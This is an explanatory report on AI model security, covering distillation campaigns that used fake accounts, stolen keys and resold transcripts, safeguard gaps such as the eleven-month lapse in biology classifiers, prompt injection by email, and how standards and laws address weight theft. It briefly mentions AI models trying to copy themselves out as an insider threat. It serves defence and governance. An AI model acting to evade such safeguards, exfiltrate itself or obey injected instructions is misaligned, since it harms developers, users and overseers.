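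SenseTime bought transcripts from companies that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company to collect such conversations.

The customers of these companies were also victims. Requests that DeepSeek passed on contained working credentials for a Russian government database, and requests that Xiaomi passed on contained the names and contact details of hundreds of users. Many of the Xiaomi requests came through routing services popular in Europe and the United States. A hospital group that chose a cheap model through such a service could have sent patient details to two companies it had never heard of.

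The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, two days before Anthropic's report. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarises the advisory, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic's list includes all of these except StepFun, as well as Xiaomi and SenseTime.

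The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the agencies also described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called a similar White House memo in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and TechRadar quoted the embassy as saying that Beijing attaches great importance to intellectual property. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that, in July talks with US officials, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

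Distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic agrees that it is a legitimate way to train a model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But the reply does not address the fake accounts and stolen keys, which are the stronger part of the accusation. The public has to rely mostly on Anthropic's reading of its own records to judge those claims. Anthropic has high confidence in its attributions, but it competes with the companies it named.

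It is harder to establish how much distillation matters. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Michael Kratsios of the White House, who wrote the April memo, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company that depends on distillation also has to keep finding ways to access newer models to copy.

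### A breach of contract, of security or of both

The risk register already lists copying a model from its answers under the protection entry. Whether the developer should treat a case as a security incident or leave it to its lawyers depends on how the copier got the answers.

| How the copier got the answers | Contract breach | Security breach |
|---|---|---|
| Through its own paid account, under its real name | Yes, if the terms forbid training competing models | No |
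| Through false identities or stolen keys | Yes | Yes |
| By buying conversations that a reseller had logged | By the reseller; the buyer may have no contract with the developer | Depends on how the reseller got access |

One objection to calling any of this a security breach is that the developer sells its answers, so a customer who keeps them has taken nothing secret. This is right about the first row. A competitor that pays its bills but breaks a term about training has committed a breach of contract, and the remedy is to end the contract.

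The objection fails for the campaigns that Anthropic describes. They used accounts that Anthropic would not have opened had it known who was behind them, and access keys that belonged to other companies. Many also aimed at Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic withholds from customers. Obtaining withheld information without permission is, by the ordinary definition, a loss of confidentiality. The August risk report, as quoted by thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines a distillation attack as requiring the copier to circumvent controls as well as violate the usage policy.

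The hypothetical developer should therefore open a security incident whenever it finds false identities or stolen keys. The security team can then warn the keys' owners, who may have had a wider break-in. If the customer's identity and keys are genuine and only the account's purpose breaks the rules, the head of abuse prevention closes the account and refers the matter to the lawyers.

### Defences against distillation and their measured effect

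Closing accounts one at a time is too slow. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a rate that could yield 10,000 transcripts in about five minutes. Limits on each account don't help much either. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account. Anthropic therefore tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them and ban each group at once. It also runs classifiers that look for signs of extraction.

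Developers can also make each transcript less useful for training a student model. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has shown customers a summary of the model's reasoning by default. With Fable 5, it added a similar step for the short explanations a model writes between actions such as running a program or opening a file. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites each explanation of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from altering the parts of a conversation that come before the model's reasoning.

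Anthropic measured the effect of the summaries and paraphrases by trying to copy its own models. It trained base models, which have had no chat training, on transcripts from its live service and tested how much they improved. According to ai.rud.is, the defences clearly reduced the improvement on coding and hacking tasks, but the results for biology were mixed, possibly because a biology answer can be mostly facts, which a paraphrase preserves, while coding over many steps depends more on the reasoning between steps.

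The test measured only what a student model gains from ordinary transcripts. It did not cover deliberate attempts to get around the defences, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against such attempts. As of mid-July 2026, the paraphrasing covered only Fable 5, and a bug had weakened it on one service for a few days after the launch.

In a case from outside the laboratory, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu then turned to another American company's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. Fable's safeguards protected Fable but moved the copying to other models. The invented developer should therefore add new safeguards to its older models as well, or retire those that are nearly as capable as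 its newest.

The shortened text also disadvantages honest customers, who see the same version as the copiers. For example, a programmer who wants to know exactly why an AI agent deleted the wrong file can read only a paraphrase.

### Eleven months without a biology filter

A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked the blocking classifiers for biological weapons. In that time, about 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges without them. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating fixed answers, according to The Next Web.

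The cause was a setting, attached to the traffic, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the record of requests that the classifiers would have flagged, so no report reached a reviewer. The monitoring data for these platforms would therefore have contained no warnings whether or not contractors had misused the model.

Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written. It rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

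- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms.
- 378 came from red-teaming.
- 62 had no such explanation.

Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could serve both good and bad purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and help with a biological weapon would probably take weeks of conversations. The finding depends on Sonnet 5's screening, since nobody read the transcripts it cleared.

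The review also suggests that an alert for any week without warnings would probably have exposed the fault within the first month or two. Spread over eleven months, the 1,197 transcripts come to between three and four a day. If they had arrived at random at that rate, the chance of a week without warnings would have been about one in 70 billion. The real chance was higher, because red-teaming comes in bursts and the original classifiers might have flagged different transcripts. As a more direct check, the invented developer can send a harmless test request through every route to the model each day and confirm that the classifier blocks it.

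Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were more likely than it had thought. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. thezvi concluded that someone who claims to have got past the classifiers may have found a route where the classifiers were not running, rather than a jailbreak. The contractors who misused a stolen key in April 2026 had such a route, because the Mythos Preview model they reached was also running without the biology blocks.

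### Thirty days of conversations

Developers can look for misuse across many requests only if they store them. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began to require that prompts and answers for its most capable models be stored for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had promised no storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks, such as state espionage and extortion campaigns, become visible only across many requests. The company had also needed to look at activity over time to catch several thieves who were using customers' stolen keys.

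The rule came with protections. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

These measures reduce the chance of abuse by Anthropic's staff, but somebody could still steal the stored text, which is sensitive. If the hospital group's assistant handles 2,000 referrals a day, a 30-day store holds 60,000. A seven-day store would hold only 14,000, but an investigator could see only a third of a three-week attack like the one with the stolen key. The longer record helps the group investigate the theft of its own key, but its patients bear the risk of a break-in at the store.

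Many customers decided that the risk was too great. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the data retention requirement led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models. After talking to more than 100 businesses, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in September. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system will keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer can use its own encryption keys. Until the system is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any data being stored. OpenAI had announced a system with a similar purpose, Private Safety Processing, in August.

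Storage under the customer's control is a good compromise when the customer is honest, because the evidence survives and the developer does not hold it. It is weaker against a customer who misuses the model, unless the developer's software can examine the data before the customer can delete it. The invented developer should offer this option only to organisations whose identity it has verified.

The hospital group can't assume it qualifies for either arrangement. AWS's terms in November still provided for up to 30 days' storage for the Fable models. The group should ask its host to confirm in writing whether it is eligible, where any monitoring data is stored and who reviews flagged conversations.

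### Blocks that hinder defenders

Someone fixing a security hole often asks the same questions as someone who wants to exploit it. Hugging Face found that blocks on such questions hindered its own defenders.

If attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier will block more honest requests than malicious ones. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 requests a day about software vulnerabilities, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier that stops 95% of the attackers' requests and only 5% of the others will block 95 malicious requests and 495 honest ones, so about five out of six blocked requests will be legitimate.

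The developer could relax the classifier, but at these numbers it may let through an attacker's request with each additional honest one. Graded access, as with Mythos 5, is the better remedy for known defenders. It works only if the defender joins before an emergency, because a company can't wait two weeks for approval during a break-in. The hospital group's head of IT security should apply for a graded-access programme now, or keep a capable open-weight model ready on the group's own machines.

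### Controls that end when the weights leave

Almost every control in the chain runs on the developer's machines, so it does not cover a stolen or published copy of the weights. The usage rules remain as licence terms, which a criminal will ignore. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei cited this lack of control as a reason open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones.

A developer can still influence what the weights contain. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on November 4.

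The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Anthropic's research on distillation suggests a reason. Anthropic found that a student model can acquire dangerous hacking or biology skills from transcripts that contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. A model that writes good software and reasons well can probably work out much of what the missing material would have taught it.

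The effect on a real attack depends on whether the attacker can try again. Suppose an attack has five steps, each as hard as a problem on the test, and the outcomes are independent. A model that succeeds at each step 90.5% of the time completes all five 61% of the time, and a model that succeeds at 81% completes them 35% of the time. If the attacker can try each step twice, the weaker model completes all five 83% of the time. Removing the data therefore helps most where a failed attempt raises an alarm. Someone with the model's weights could also train the missing knowledge back in, although that takes data, skill and computing power that not every criminal has.

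The invented developer could filter its training data in the same way without publishing anything, and the effect would carry over to a stolen copy. However, the model would then be worse at finding vulnerabilities in its customers' own software. If the developer sells to security companies, it could instead train a separate model for them on the full data and guard those weights at a higher security level.

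## Choosing among standards and voluntary frameworks

The developer and the hospital group now have more possible controls than either could introduce in a year. Standards and frameworks can help them choose, and some let outsiders check the result. These documents serve three purposes: describing how to run a programme, listing requirements or controls, and cataloguing attacks. An organisation that adopts two documents with the same purpose will repeat much of the work and may still have nothing that serves the other two purposes.

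The main publishers are NIST, ETSI, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and two American non-profits: OWASP, which works on software security, and MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government.

| Document | Main job | Whom it suits | Certificate available | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Managing a security programme | Organisations whose customers want proof of security | Yes | In use |
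| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI across an organisation | Organisations whose customers ask how they govern AI | Yes | In use |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Managing a programme, by ranking security outcomes for AI | Organisations that already use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | No | Preliminary draft |
| NIST's control overlays | Listing controls | Organisations that already use NIST's control catalogue | No | In preparation |
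| ETSI EN 304 223 | Listing requirements | Buyers and suppliers of AI, especially in Europe | Not of the ISO kind | Published |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Cataloguing attacks, with advice on each | Security engineers | No, it is guidance | Published in October |
| OWASP's lists | Cataloguing attacks and weaknesses | People who build or test AI applications | No | In use |
| MITRE ATLAS | Cataloguing attacks | Red teams and security analysts | No | In use |

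### Two ISO certificates

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. An organisation decides which parts of its business to cover, assesses the risks there and chooses controls. The 2022 edition has an annex of 93 reference controls, from staff screening to encryption, and the organisation has to justify each one it leaves out. An outside auditor checks the arrangements before issuing a certificate and returns regularly afterwards.

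ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same management method as ISO/IEC 27001 to AI. It adds an assessment of how an AI system could affect people and society, and controls on data, development and information for users. Security is only part of what it covers, so a developer could earn the certificate with careful impact assessments while its weights were still at SL2. ISO/IEC 27001 is therefore the better choice for preventing theft, although the developer must itself add model weights and prompt injection to the risk assessment.

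A certificate covers only the part of the business that the organisation chose to include. The hypothetical developer could certify its sales offices and customer database and leave out the cluster where it trains models. The hospital group should therefore ask a supplier for its certificate, the certificate's scope and the list of controls the supplier left out.

### What the Cyber AI Profile contains

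NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a general guide made up of 106 outcomes, such as keeping and testing backups. In the draft Profile, Megas and colleagues went through these outcomes and noted what AI changes about them. They used three focus areas:

- Secure deals with protecting an organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers.
- Defend deals with using AI for security work, such as sorting alerts, and with the risks of doing so.
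- Thwart deals with attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails or new malware.

An organisation that uses no AI still needs the Thwart area. None of the three areas is designed for a developer whose customers use its system to attack other people, so that developer needs another source of controls for the misuse entry in its risk register.

Each outcome has a priority rating in each focus area, for a total of 318 ratings. A 1 means high priority, to address first, and a 2 means moderate priority, to address next. A 3 means "foundational", which Megas and colleagues distinguish from low priority because the outcome still matters but is less urgent. The ratings do not measure difficulty. Megas and colleagues call the ranking subjective and expect organisations to adjust it.

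The row for outcome PR.AA-01, on managing the identities and credentials of users, services and hardware, shows how this works.

| Focus area | Priority | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | AI systems may need their own identities and credentials, so that the organisation can trace their actions |
| Defend | 2 | AI can flag unusual logins; each defensive AI agent needs a unique identity |
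| Thwart | 1 | Standard practices apply, but AI makes stealing credentials easier |

The hospital group can follow both the Secure advice and the earlier rule that its assistant should use the clerk's login. The assistant can have its own identity in the logs while the records system checks the clerk's permissions, so an investigator can see that the assistant opened a record and for which clerk.

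The Thwart rating shows that a high priority does not always mean new work. If the group already manages its passwords and accounts well, it may only need to check them sooner.

The rating scale may not last. At an April 2026 session, recorded in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the agency put four options to participants:

1. Keep the three levels and define them better.
2. Add a fourth level for the work to do before anything else.
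3. Rate how far the AI considerations differ from traditional ones, instead of how urgent they are.
4. Drop the priorities and keep the explanations.

The third option would rate how much a practice differs from standard practice, not how urgent it is. In NIST's mock-up, the Thwart cell for PR.AA-01 was rated "Substantial", although the text beside it still described standard practices. That rating makes sense as a measure of urgency but not of difference. An organisation that uses the draft now should write down its own reason for each priority, so that the reasons still apply if the scale changes.

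### A draft with two names

The Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) is still a preliminary draft, dated December 16, 2025. The comment period closed on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*, 144 submissions contained more than 1,400 comments, over half of them technical points about individual outcomes. Some commenters asked for more on AI agents and suppliers, or for a sortable version. NIST still plans an initial public draft, another workshop and possibly a second draft before the final version.

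NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST retitled the page after an executive order of September 29, 2026, required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST did not change documents it had already issued, so the draft is still called the Cyber AI Profile.

The change can mislead readers because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while "Generative SI" on NIST's page means ordinary generative AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use the old term. The hospital group should search for both names, cite the draft by its number and date, and define "SI" if the term appears in a contract.

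### Control overlays that are still in preparation

NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, each with a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one situation. To build each AI overlay, NIST picks a use case, assesses the risks, tailors existing controls to them and then looks for risks those controls miss. NIST expects most of the controls to resemble those for other software.

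Its April plan had an overview, NISTIR 8605, and four volumes:

| Volume | Subject | Which invented organisation would use it |
|---|---|---|
| 8605A | Predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts demand | Neither, for the risks discussed here |
| 8605B | Generative AI | Hospital group |
| 8605C | Developing secure AI systems | Developer |
| 8605D | AI agents | Hospital group |

NIST has not issued any of these overlays. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers only the overview and the predictive volume. NIST had aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By April 2026, the plan for the series extended into early 2027.

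The developer overlay could be the most useful in the series for protecting model weights, but it also needs the most preparatory work. NIST proposed linking SP 800-53 controls to its guidance on secure development and on model misuse, "resources pending". The hypothetical developer should use SP 800-53 directly rather than wait for the overlay. The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they need.

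### ISO/IEC 27090 and ETSI EN 304 223

ISO/IEC 27090 covers deliberate attacks on AI systems. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a guide by a company that follows these standards, counts at least a dozen, including data poisoning, model stealing and prompt injection. The standard spends about a page on each, explaining how the attack works, what it could do and how to detect and reduce it. One annex matches attacks to assets and to stages of a system's life, which would help a team starting a risk register.

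IsecT criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders. The standard also leaves out people who use AI to attack others. An organisation relying on it alone would therefore miss risks such as a nurse pasting a patient record into a chatbot, and an AI developer would miss the whole category of misuse.

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022 and took four years. Attack techniques can change much in that time, so the standard's general advice will probably stay useful longer than its list of attacks.

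ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline requirements that a buyer can put into a contract. It has 13 principles across five stages, from design to end of life. ETSI released it in December 2025 and announced it on January 14, 2026. Estonia and Slovenia have adopted it as a national standard. The Slovenian record, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), excludes academics who build and test systems only for research and will never deploy them.

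The Estonian record, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation. Meeting the standard is good evidence of care, but it does not necessarily mean that an organisation complies with any particular law. Anyone can download the text for free, whereas ISO sells its standards.

### Catalogues of attacks

OWASP's Top Ten for applications built on language models is short enough to read in an afternoon. The 2025 edition starts with prompt injection and also covers disclosure of sensitive information, supply chain weaknesses and "excessive agency", which is giving a model more tools or permissions than its task needs. OWASP's AI Exchange is a longer guide that pairs threats with controls, such as limits on how many requests a user can make.

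MITRE ATLAS is more detailed. It groups attack techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and includes real cases and mitigations. A red team can use it to plan an attack from start to finish, and an analyst can use its codes to describe an incident in terms other organisations recognise.

A programmer building the hospital group's assistant can start with OWASP's ten items, while the developer's security team needs the detail in ATLAS. Neither catalogue includes the likelihood of an attack on a particular organisation's systems.

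### A contractor copies the weights

Suppose 60 people can open the developer's weight file, four of them work for a contractor, and one of those four copies the file to a portable drive. The developer looks for help in four documents.

| Document | Clause or control that applies | Technical or organisational | What is missing for this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, 2022 edition | Annex controls on screening and supplier agreements | Organisational | How thorough the checks must be |
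| | Annex controls on access restriction and data leakage prevention | Technical | How much data may leave |
| Cyber AI Profile | PR.AA-05, on permissions, least privilege and separation of duties | Both | How many people may have access |
| | DE.CM-03, on monitoring what staff do | Mostly technical | Who reads the alerts, and how soon |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | The guidance on model stealing, and clause 7 on mitigations | Guidance for choosing either | Much attention to insiders |
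| MITRE ATLAS | AML.M0005, on access to stored models, and AML.M0012, on encryption | Technical | Vetting and contracts |

Under Secure, the Profile gives the monitoring of staff a rating of 2 and the monitoring of outside service providers a rating of 1. A contractor could fall under either, so the developer should use the higher rating.

Outcome GV.RR-04, on security in personnel practices, is also rated 1, but its text is about hiring and training people who understand AI and does not mention vetting. The closest it comes is a reference to PS-07, the SP 800-53 control on outside personnel. A team that read only the row's summary would assume the Profile covered the contractor's background check.

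None of the four documents specifies which attacker the controls must withstand, and this is their largest omission. Two developers could both report that they had met PR.AA-05. One might let 60 people open the file at any time and review the access list once a year. The other might let ten people open it, for an hour at a time, after a colleague approves. The contractor would have little trouble at the first company and much more at the second.

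RAND's security levels provide the missing target. The hypothetical developer has already chosen SL3, which covers attacks by insiders, so its record for this risk should list "PR.AA-05, to SL3" and specify how many people have access, who approves requests and whether the servers accept portable drives. An auditor can then test the control against the attackers SL3 covers.

### One email reaches the hospital's records

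The catalogues are more useful for dealing with the email that makes the hospital group's assistant disclose patient records. OWASP lists prompt injection first, and ISO/IEC 27090 has guidance on it. Both describe the attack, but the group still has to choose the controls.

The closest outcome in the Profile is PR.DS-10, which covers protecting data while a system is using it and has priority 1 under Secure. Megas and colleagues write that a search by meaning is harder to confine than an ordinary database query, which returns exactly what the programmer allowed. They advise treating a model as being as sensitive as the data it can access. By that rule, the assistant needs the same protection as the patient records.

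The practical advice on filtering a model's output, removing sensitive data while the system runs and limiting access is in the Defend column, which covers the use of AI for security work. Because the group's assistant is not a security tool, a reader might follow only the Secure column and miss this advice.

Most of these controls are technical. ATLAS also has mitigations for AI agent permissions, and the Profile refers to three of them (AML.M0026, AML.M0027 and AML.M0028) under PR.AA-05. How many records the assistant may expose if an attack succeeds is an organisational decision, and none of these entries gives a limit. The group's earlier decision to keep outside email in a separate session sets that limit at zero for this attack.

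### Do the frameworks duplicate one another?

Security managers have good reason to complain about the number of frameworks. EN 304 223 was developed from an ETSI specification published eight months earlier. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it also builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. A company that followed all four documents as they appeared would have answered many of the same questions four times.

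NIST heard the same complaint while preparing the Profile. Contributors told the agency not to "reinvent the wheel" and to identify only what is new. Much of the draft repeats ordinary practice. For 11 of its 21 governance outcomes outside the supply-chain category, the Secure column contains only a note that standard practices apply.

The other ten contain something specific to AI, such as deciding who is accountable for what an autonomous system does. A general standard can cover prompt injection or model theft, but only if someone thinks to add them. NIST also heard that few people have training in both security and AI. A specialised document is most useful where that is true, because it lists attacks the security team might not know and gives the AI team an idea of how security staff work.

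Specialised documents also go out of date faster. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the Profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms among the main themes of a January discussion. NIST has since changed from "AI" to "SI", which has made the terms less consistent.

The duplication wastes the most time when an organisation collects evidence for each framework separately. Suppose the developer does this for all 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27001 and all 106 outcomes in the Profile. At three hours each, the work takes about 600 hours. If the developer instead keeps one list of its own controls and finds that existing evidence covers 85 of the 106 outcomes, only 21 need new evidence. The total falls to about 370 hours, including 15 minutes to match each outcome to the list. The times and the overlap are invented,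 but the saving grows with each framework that a customer or regulator adds.

The complaint is therefore a good reason not to run several programmes, but a weaker reason not to read several documents. Organisations should base the work on one general standard and use specialised ones to fill its gaps.

### A minimum set for each organisation

The developer needs three documents:

- ISO/IEC 27001, with the training cluster and every copy of the weights inside the certificate's scope. It covers staff and suppliers, which the attack catalogues largely leave out, and customers recognise the certificate.
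- RAND's report on model weights, because the developer needs a stated attacker and the other documents do not supply one.
- MITRE ATLAS, to plan tests and check that the risk assessment has not missed a method of attack.

The developer can leave ISO/IEC 42001 until customers ask for it. The two standards share a structure, so work on the first will not be wasted when the developer adds the second. These standards and frameworks hardly cover misuse by customers, so the developer has to rely on the chain of controls described earlier to address it.

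The hospital group can manage with less, because it holds no weights and already has a security programme:

- That existing programme, whether the group built it on ISO/IEC 27001 or on NIST's framework. A separate programme for one assistant would create a second list of owners and reviews.
- ETSI EN 304 223, as a checklist for buying and running the assistant. It is free and short, and the head of purchasing can attach it to a contract.
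- OWASP's Top Ten, for testing the assistant before each major update.

The group should ask its cloud host for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers the service it rents, but it does not need its own certificate just to use the assistant. If its programme follows NIST's framework, it can add the Profile's Secure column and the Defend entry for PR.DS-10 now, with both labelled as draft guidance. The assistant's manager should review the choice when NIST issues the volumes on generative AI and agents, and the developer's head of security should do so when the volume for developers appears.

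## What laws and regulators require

The standards and frameworks the two organisations chose are voluntary, although a certificate or completed checklist can help them show that they comply with a law. As of December 2026, four legal provisions deal directly with the security of AI models or systems: two articles of the European Union's AI Act, a California statute and a New York statute.

| Law | Who has the duties | What they must protect | What they must report | When it applies | Maximum fine |
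|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The system, against outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance | Nothing under this article | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The model and its physical infrastructure | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Since August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 | The same |
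| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train; the heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Unreleased weights, in the way the developer's own framework describes | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same developers | Much the same | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

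Whether the hypothetical developer falls under the last three depends on how much computation it used for training, not on the size of its weight file. A common estimate of that computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If all one trillion parameters are used for every token and the developer trained on 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the American threshold and well above the 10^25 at which the AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable.

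Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model used 50 billion per token, the same training would take 6 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. California also counts later rounds of training, such as reinforcement learning, so the developer should keep a running total. The examples below assume that this total has reached 1.2 × 10^26 operations and that the developer had revenue of $600 million last year and sells in Europe, California and New York.

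### High-risk systems in Europe

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or law enforcement, or is a safety component in a regulated product such as a medical device. *Article 15* requires these systems to be protected, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

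That qualification leaves much undefined. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but does not name cybersecurity, so providers have little to measure their security against. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the security provisions of Articles 15 and 55. However, Article 15 applies to the whole system, which helps providers because they can address prompt injection through controls around the model.

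These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for regulated products. The EU's legislators said they did this mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. The duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin unless its design changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and deployers have until August 2, 2030, to comply.

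The hospital group's assistant summarises records and drafts replies, so it is probably not high-risk. It could become high-risk if the group used it to decide which emergency patients to see first. The group would then have the duties of both a provider and a deployer, because its own staff built the assistant.

### The most capable models in Europe

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. Their providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A recital, which explains the law without adding duties, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing algorithms, servers and datasets as well as weights (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose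 AI Models with Systemic Risk*). Because the recital includes algorithms, the European rules give some attention to research secrets, whereas California's security requirement mentions only weights.

The Omnibus did not change these duties. According to the law firm Cooley, they have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The 3% figure exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million.

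A provider can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive evidence. A provider that does not sign has to show the Commission some other adequate means. The safety and security chapter, published separately as the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), fills much of the gap left by the word "adequate", because it requires each signatory to name the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include at least:

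- outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with attack infrastructure already in place but no access to the target
- insiders, including senior managers, senior researchers, infiltrators and AI models that try to copy themselves out, as well as accidental leaks
- any other attackers the signatory expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do

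The outside groups are almost the same as RAND's third class of attacker, so the Code's minimum is close to SL3. The Code is stricter about insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3, which does not cover people with standing access to the weights. The Code does not name states, but a developer that expects a foreign intelligence service to want its model has to add them to the attackers it defends against.

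The Code also lists specific security measures. A signatory may replace one with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but must justify the choice in a report to the AI Office. The report must also explain how the protection compares with standards or guidance such as RAND's. The AI Office normally receives the full report by the time the model goes on the market, while the public receives at most a summary with sensitive details removed.

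The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so signatories no longer have to protect less capable models under this commitment.

A model that only equals the best open-weight model does not qualify for the exemption. The hypothetical developer had planned to settle for SL2 if an equally capable open-weight model appeared. As a signatory, it could not, because its security goal would still have to include SL3-level attackers. Article 55 itself contains no such exemption, and the Code still requires incident reporting for exempt models.

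### California and New York

SB 53 was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, but it sets no minimum level of security. Large frontier developers are those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

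A developer that promises SL2 and delivers it has therefore complied, even if its model should be protected at SL3. This gives developers a reason to promise little, since a more ambitious promise creates more ways to break the law. A developer may also redact details for security reasons, as long as it explains what kind of information it removed and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

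The statute does not define "unreleased". The hypothetical developer's customers use its model every day, but the developer has never published the weights. The safer reading is that these weights are still unreleased, because the rule is meant to prevent theft and a thief gains just as much from stealing the weights of a model already in use.

Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. If the hypothetical developer's revenue were $400 million, it would not have to publish a framework. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the statute's fines apply only to large frontier developers.

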